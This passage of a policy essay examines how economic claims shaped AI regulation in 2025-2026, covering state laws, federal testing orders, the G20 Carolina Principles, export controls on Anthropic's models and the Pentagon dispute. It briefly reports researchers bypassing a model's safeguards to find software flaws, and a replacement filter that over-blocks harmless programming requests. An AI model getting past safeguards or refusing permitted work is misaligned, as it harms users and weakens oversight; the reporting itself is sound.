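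The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. States with "onerous" laws can lose part of their broadband funding. A state that keeps a strict AI law may have more to fear from the federal government than from AI companies moving away. If a state backs down, that doesn't necessarily mean it was afraid of losing investment.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a year later, the administration still had no statute to rely on. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to do this.

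In a June 2026 draft bill, two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, tried to combine limits on state laws with federal safety requirements. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

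Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which should help her proposal.

### The testing order of June 2026

Trump himself came close to regulating the most powerful AI models in May 2026, after officials became alarmed about their ability to find weaknesses in software. In April, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called an urgent meeting to warn bank executives about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. A planned executive order would have set up a voluntary programme for testing such models before release. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order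 to rein in AI* that Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony on 21 May.

Trump said he postponed the executive order mainly because the United States was ahead of China and everyone else in AI, and he didn't want to endanger that lead. He also said that AI was bringing in a lot of jobs, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (2026). This is one of the clearest cases of an official mentioning AI jobs while holding back a safety measure, although the measure was a voluntary testing programme and wouldn't have prevented anyone from building a data centre.

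Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been trying to change Trump's mind. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three spoke to him between the previous evening and that morning. Sacks believes any federal AI regulation would hurt innovation and the business interests of American technology companies, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reported that the campaign succeeded because it appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

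These calls were an exercise of instrumental power, even if the callers talked about the economy. OpenAI supported the order, so the industry was not united against it. PYMNTS reported that Musk denied pressing for the delay. One of Axios's sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the callers may have been telling him what he already thought.

Twelve days later Trump signed a different version. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. The order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for new models.

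A waiting period of up to 90 days was considered in the earlier draft, according to the legal site Mondaq. If a developer releases a new model every six months, a 90-day wait takes up about half of that time and a 30-day wait about a sixth. The real delay would be shorter if the company used the wait to prepare the product for sale. A shorter period saves companies some time, but it also gives the government less time to find dangerous abilities.

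The government shortened the period soon after the phone calls, but people had also raised practical objections that could explain the change. One of Axios's industry sources asked whether a 90-day period would prevent companies from sharing models with allied countries for their own safety tests. The same source questioned why the Treasury should have a leading role in cybersecurity, and the signed order still gives it one.

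The signed order opens by crediting deregulation with increasing investment in AI. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said in a social media post that it wasn't overseeing AI models because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Cooperation is voluntary under the order, but Mondaq warns that developers may find it risky to refuse.

### What Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit

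Trump's speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 seems to be his broadest rejection of AI regulation, but news outlets differ on one important word. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his term for AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has the same sentence with "globalist" instead of "robust".

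Trump was rejecting strong rules of any kind, including American ones, if he said "robust", but mainly international rules if he said "globalist". In the latter case, his statement would be much weaker evidence of his views on laws in Colorado or California. Euronews also took him to mean international regulation in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), which fits a speech to foreign leaders. Without a recording to confirm which word he used, the speech is weak evidence of his views on domestic safety laws.

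In both versions of the passage, he says that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, and he mentions neither jobs nor growth. His reference to stifling AI could include economic harm, but he has often said that international rules might hold the United States back against China, and that concern would be enough to explain the speech.

### The Carolina Principles

The administration had already persuaded other governments to endorse a lighter approach to AI regulation. All members of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, backed the non-binding Carolina Principles at a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September 2026, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

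*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, from the G20, opens with an explicit economic argument that new technologies can raise productivity and growth and create jobs. Under the principles, governments should use existing rules where appropriate and write new ones only for problems that existing law can't adequately address. When they evaluate a rule, they should consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". This is good advice but incomplete, because the harm from approving a dangerous tool too early matters just as much. The text is less specific about how to weigh that harm, calling for a balance of risks and opportunities "where appropriate".

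The text is also milder than some accounts of it. The Star reports that it calls on governments to avoid creating new regulators for AI. The published version doesn't mention AI or tell governments to avoid new regulators, though its preference for existing frameworks suggests a similar position. It also lets each country apply the principles flexibly, which may explain why China, Russia and European countries all agreed to it. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that major differences over oversight and safety remained.

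Industry leaders at the meeting also disagreed about regulation. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reports that Musk criticised European regulation for holding back technology, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged governments to establish safety testing. A government that follows the principles could still require such testing if it decided that existing laws left a gap.

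### How often did the economic argument matter?

Officials mentioned the economy in most of these decisions, but they nearly always had other reasons too:

| Decision | Economic claim in the official reason? | Other reasons that may have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | Mentioned the industry's size, but not as a reason for the veto | Technical objections, though SB 53 had a similar focus on large models |
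| Amendments to the RAISE Act | No, although opponents made such claims | Consistency with California, lobbying |
| Replacement of Colorado's law | Yes, innovation and entrepreneurship | Lawsuits, federal pressure, complexity |
| EU postponement | Yes, the burden on business | Standards were not ready |
| Order against state laws | Yes, investment and start-ups | Foreign competition, objections to what the laws require |
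| Postponed testing order | Yes, jobs | Competition with China, Trump's dislike of regulation |
| Signed testing order | Yes, investment | Free speech, competition with China |
| Trump's summit speech | No explicit mention of jobs or growth | Opposition to international rules |
| Carolina Principles | Yes, growth and jobs | Few countries had reason to refuse a non-binding text |

There is much stronger evidence that economic claims gave officials an acceptable way to explain their decisions than that the claims changed their minds. Colorado comes closest to showing a change of mind, because Polis expressed the same concern about industry when he signed the first law and when he replaced it two years later. But he signed the first law despite that concern, so the concern can't have been decisive on its own.

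Newsom's veto message and Trump's two orders also contain no estimate of what a particular rule would cost. They describe the industry's importance in general terms, with figures such as 32 leading companies or trillions of dollars of investment. If impact studies influenced these decisions, they probably did so by strengthening an impression that AI matters to the economy, which officials could also have got from the news.

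### Which duties survived

The duties that survived mostly require companies to disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Colorado's new law requires businesses to disclose and explain automated decisions. The American states dropped annual audits, shutdown capability, broad liability for harm, bans on releasing dangerous models, and Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination. The EU has kept its risk-assessment duties but postponed them.

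Compliance cost explains only part of this pattern. Impact assessments take a lot of staff time, so dropping them saves companies money. But California also dropped the duty to be able to shut a model down, even though a developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually do this cheaply. Colorado kept human review, which could be expensive for a business that makes thousands of automated decisions, but let businesses refuse unreasonable requests.

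Liability is a harder case because it costs a developer nothing until something goes wrong. Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year publishing and updating its safety plan. If it also faces a 0.1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion for a catastrophe, its expected liability is $10 million a year, five times as much. The company and its investors might reasonably fear liability more than paperwork. But the $10 billion would reflect harm to other people, and without liability, the victims or taxpayers would bear that loss instead of the company.

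Another explanation is that companies care about who decides whether a model is safe enough. A developer that publishes its own safety plan still makes that decision, while an auditor, a court or an attorney general could overrule the developer. This fits the loss of audits, liability and release bans better than compliance cost does. It also fits the federal order, which keeps testing voluntary and rules out a licence. Sacks raised a similar objection in September, when he said companies could slow down if they wished but opposed a system of government approvals.

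Too few laws exist to test these explanations properly. New York copied much of California's text, so the two states don't provide independent evidence about which duties can survive. Audits are also still being debated, since Obernolte and Trahan included them in their June draft in exchange for limits on state laws.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the constitutional right to free speech. Because this objection doesn't depend on jobs or growth, a court that accepted it could strike down even a disclosure rule that costs companies little.

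## When economic importance does not protect a company

The Trump administration opposes most AI regulation and credits its own policies with trillions of dollars of investment. But in 2026 it acted twice against Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI developers. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models.

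### Eighteen days without two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners who used it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

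The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same weaknesses. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every leading developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This argument resembles Sacks's warning about halting progress in AI, but it is better because Anthropic predicts the effect of a particular standard.

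The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers were due to regain access to Fable the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, a burden that an estimate of compliance staff's hours would not include.

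Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The new filter is another possible reason for the reversal. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic partly to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". That might include economic leadership, but he didn't mention jobs or growth in the statement.

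### One company or the whole industry

The withdrawal cost the economy much less than it cost Anthropic. Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models stayed on sale. Suppose customers would have spent $100 million on the two models in those 18 days, but instead spent $60 million on older Anthropic models and $30 million with other American developers. Anthropic would have lost $40 million in sales, while the American industry as a whole would have lost only $10 million. An official could therefore believe that AI is vital to the economy and still expect little economic harm from restricting one AI company.

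The restriction would cost more if other companies came to expect the same treatment. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to licensing, although Trump's June order rules out a mandatory licence. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its view. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), from a political risk firm, warned that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

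Security therefore took priority over the early release of at least two companies' products. But the delays lasted weeks and didn't stop anyone from building a data centre. The administration has not shown that it would accept a large fall in AI investment for the sake of security.

Unpredictable enforcement may discourage investment more than the delays themselves, because a developer can plan for a 30-day test but not for a letter that arrives at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and takes effect at once. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that in October the administration still hadn't published its framework for testing models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approval process as "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

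### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The American military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security.

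Anthropic says the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation during the lawsuit. The court weighed a contained financial harm to one company against the needs of the military, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026).

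In September the same court upheld the designation, two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could make a model shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety.

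Claude's usefulness hurt Anthropic in this dispute. Because operations depended on the model, a sudden shutdown could have endangered people, which gave the Pentagon more reason to care about the company's conditions. The Pentagon also had another supplier. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

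The case shows that officials will harm a valuable AI company for reasons other than safety. It does not show that they would put safety requirements ahead of growth, because the government penalised the company for insisting on limits.

### When voters pay attention

Companies have more influence over rules that few voters notice, as Culpepper argued, but voters' attention to data centres has risen sharply. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states in November 2026. Voters went against the industry in 40 of them, and almost 20 were in Ohio.

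The economic argument should have been strongest here, because a construction ban stops investment by design. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that Goldman Sachs warned short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the country's planned data-centre expansion. PwC linked 1.7 million jobs to the industry's capital spending in 2024. If that spending fell by 45%, about 770,000 of those jobs would be affected, though fewer would be lost if builders found other projects or companies built elsewhere.

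Voters may have had good reasons to accept that risk. Many of the jobs PwC counts are at suppliers elsewhere, and Yue and Zeng found that data centres added very few jobs outside cities. Residents of the host county have to live near the data centre and may pay more for electricity.

Some politicians have responded to worries about utility bills without opposing the construction of data centres. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 race for governor of Virginia by linking high utility bills to a promise that data centres would "pay their fair share". Governor Hochul of New York promised to make them pay more tax. Such charges make data centres more expensive, but companies can still build them.

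Public support for regulating AI itself came before the surge in attention. In May 2025 more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy, according to a survey cited in Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. Officials can safely ignore such a majority if few people base their vote on the issue. Ignoring it had become riskier by November 2026, when 56% of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage.

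Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He and the exit poll could both be right, because voters can call AI a major factor and choose the party they would have chosen anyway.

### Campaign money in the midterms

AI-focused campaign groups spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, by Gage's count. These are the three main networks:

| Network | Main supporters | Result in November |
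|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Leading the Future wants a single federal law to override state AI laws. It launched with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Its side also spent $27.9 million, less than its opponents' $44.4 million.

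Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Anthropic, an AI company, had given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so the results were a defeat for only part of the industry.

Party affiliation explains much of this record. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Republicans tended to lose whether the money behind them came from opponents or supporters of regulation. Gage makes the same point about the ten defeated candidates, most of whom were Republicans. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters punished candidates for being friendly to AI companies.

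They may still change how legislators behave. The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that members of Congress would be less afraid of the industry's campaign money, and that a law in early 2027 would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. The law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Such a change would reduce the industry's instrumental power but not its structural power, because the country would still have as many data centres. The election also casts doubt on Sacks's political advice. He had argued that economic growth was popular even if AI was not. The president's party lost heavily despite fast economic growth in the third quarter, though other issues may explain the defeat.

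### Promising jobs and predicting job losses

The American Edge Project promises 5.4 million jobs from new data centres. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. An official who hears both claims may be unsure whether AI will create jobs or destroy them.

Both could be true, because the first concerns people who build and run data centres and the second concerns people whose employers buy AI. They are also connected, because technology companies have to earn back what they spend on data centres, and one reason customers pay for AI is to save on wages. Suppose an insurer pays $2 million a year for an AI service that replaces 40 clerks, and the money supports 12 jobs at the AI company and its suppliers. An impact study of the AI industry would count the 12 jobs, but the country would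 have 28 fewer jobs overall until the clerks found other work or the insurer's savings led to hiring elsewhere.

Lindblom thought that governments defer to business because officials fear being blamed for unemployment. The promise of jobs gives officials a reason to leave the AI industry alone. But if predictions of mass unemployment convince voters that AI will put them out of work, the same fear gives officials a reason to regulate the industry.

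However, the rules that worried workers want may differ from safety requirements. Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks would not help the insurer's clerks. They might prefer help with retraining, a tax on AI companies or limits on automation, and some of those could reduce investment more than a testing rule would.

Hallas (2026) reports in *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* that experts quoted in October said the AI jobs landscape had turned out far better than forecast, even in industries considered sensitive to AI. Large job losses could still come later, since many businesses use AI only lightly so far. But the experts' assessment gives officials a reason to treat executives' predictions of job losses as cautiously as trade associations' promises of new jobs.

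### Why companies ask for rules

ABC News reported that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all sought more government oversight of AI in September 2026. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) also describes warnings from Microsoft and critics' fears that regulation would stifle innovation.

The executives may sincerely fear what their products could do. A company that takes the danger seriously has a practical reason to want a law, because acting alone is expensive. Suppose careful testing delays a model by two months and the company loses $50 million in sales to a rival that skips the tests. A law requiring both companies to test would remove the rival's advantage. Sincere concern and self-interest are then hard to tell apart, because either could lead the company to support the same rule.

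Companies may also want one national rule instead of many state ones. Brockman helped fund a campaign to override state laws while his colleague Altman was asking for federal oversight. Musk's company had sued to block Colorado's law. These actions are more consistent with accepting some regulation but wanting to choose who writes it than with a general wish for strict rules.

A third suspicion is that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation entrenches established firms. The effect depends on which firms a law covers. California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers with large revenues, so it burdens Anthropic and mostly spares start-ups. A threshold based on computing power could cover smaller developers, as Sacks warned.

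After June, companies had another motive for supporting regulation. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the administration's plan to vet models had left some in the industry yearning for Biden-style regulation. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in law, and that the order against Fable hadn't followed such a process. It said it had already publicly supported giving the government this power, so the withdrawal of its models can't be the only reason for its position.

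Anthropic's $40 million donation shows that it wanted regulation enough to spend money supporting it, but does not show why. The motive matters when legislators decide who a law should cover and whether it should override state laws. It matters less when an official judges whether a testing rule would drive companies away. If the companies that would bear most of the cost ask for the rule, the official has good reason to doubt that they would leave because of it.

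### Economic weight as a reason for oversight

Regulators supervise banks closely largely because a bank's failure harms other people. When a large bank collapses, depositors panic, other banks lose money and businesses can't borrow. Since the 2008 crisis, international standards have required the largest and most connected banks to hold extra capital. Supervisors treat a bank's importance as a reason to be stricter before anything goes wrong, whereas prosecutors were lenient with HSBC because of its importance.

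The same reasoning could apply to AI companies. Suppose a rule lowers the chance that a company fails in a given year from 2% to 1%. The rule is worth $10 million a year if the failure would cost other people $1 billion, and $5 billion a year if it would cost them $500 billion. In the decision rule introduced earlier, B > C + pL, the industry's size can therefore raise B, the benefit of regulation, as well as L, the loss if investment leaves.

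The Bank of England, which once resisted the banks' warnings about capital, has itself warned about AI. Its Financial Policy Committee raised concerns about AI companies' share prices in October 2025, and its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 warned about the links between AI companies and credit markets. The Bank warned about AI borrowing again in November 2026. If companies borrow heavily to build data centres and AI earns less than they expected, their lenders may lose money too.

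The risk is greater when companies fund their own customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales. Investors who see only the sales may think demand is stronger than it is. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer.

Shares in AI companies fell in the autumn of 2026, and such falls can affect people who have nothing to do with AI. If, as Knightley assumes, people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, every $1 trillion households lose would reduce consumer spending by about $15 billion a year.

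Opponents of regulation could attribute a fall in share prices to the threat of new rules. Investors who expect a new Congress to restrict data centres may sell AI shares before any law passes, much as Block's account of business confidence would predict. But investors may also sell because they doubt that AI will earn back what companies spend on it, and lighter regulation wouldn't remove that doubt.

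A cloud company is less likely than a bank to collapse in a week, because depositors can withdraw their money overnight, while bondholders usually have to wait years for repayment. A cloud company may also have large profits from other businesses, and its data centres would still work under a new owner. A heavily indebted start-up that rents its computers has much less protection.

Financial risk justifies only certain kinds of oversight. Regulators could require AI companies to disclose their debts and long-term commitments, or check whether banks and insurers could survive losses on AI loans. Neither would reveal whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. A safety test might, and the case for requiring one grows as more people and businesses rely on the model.
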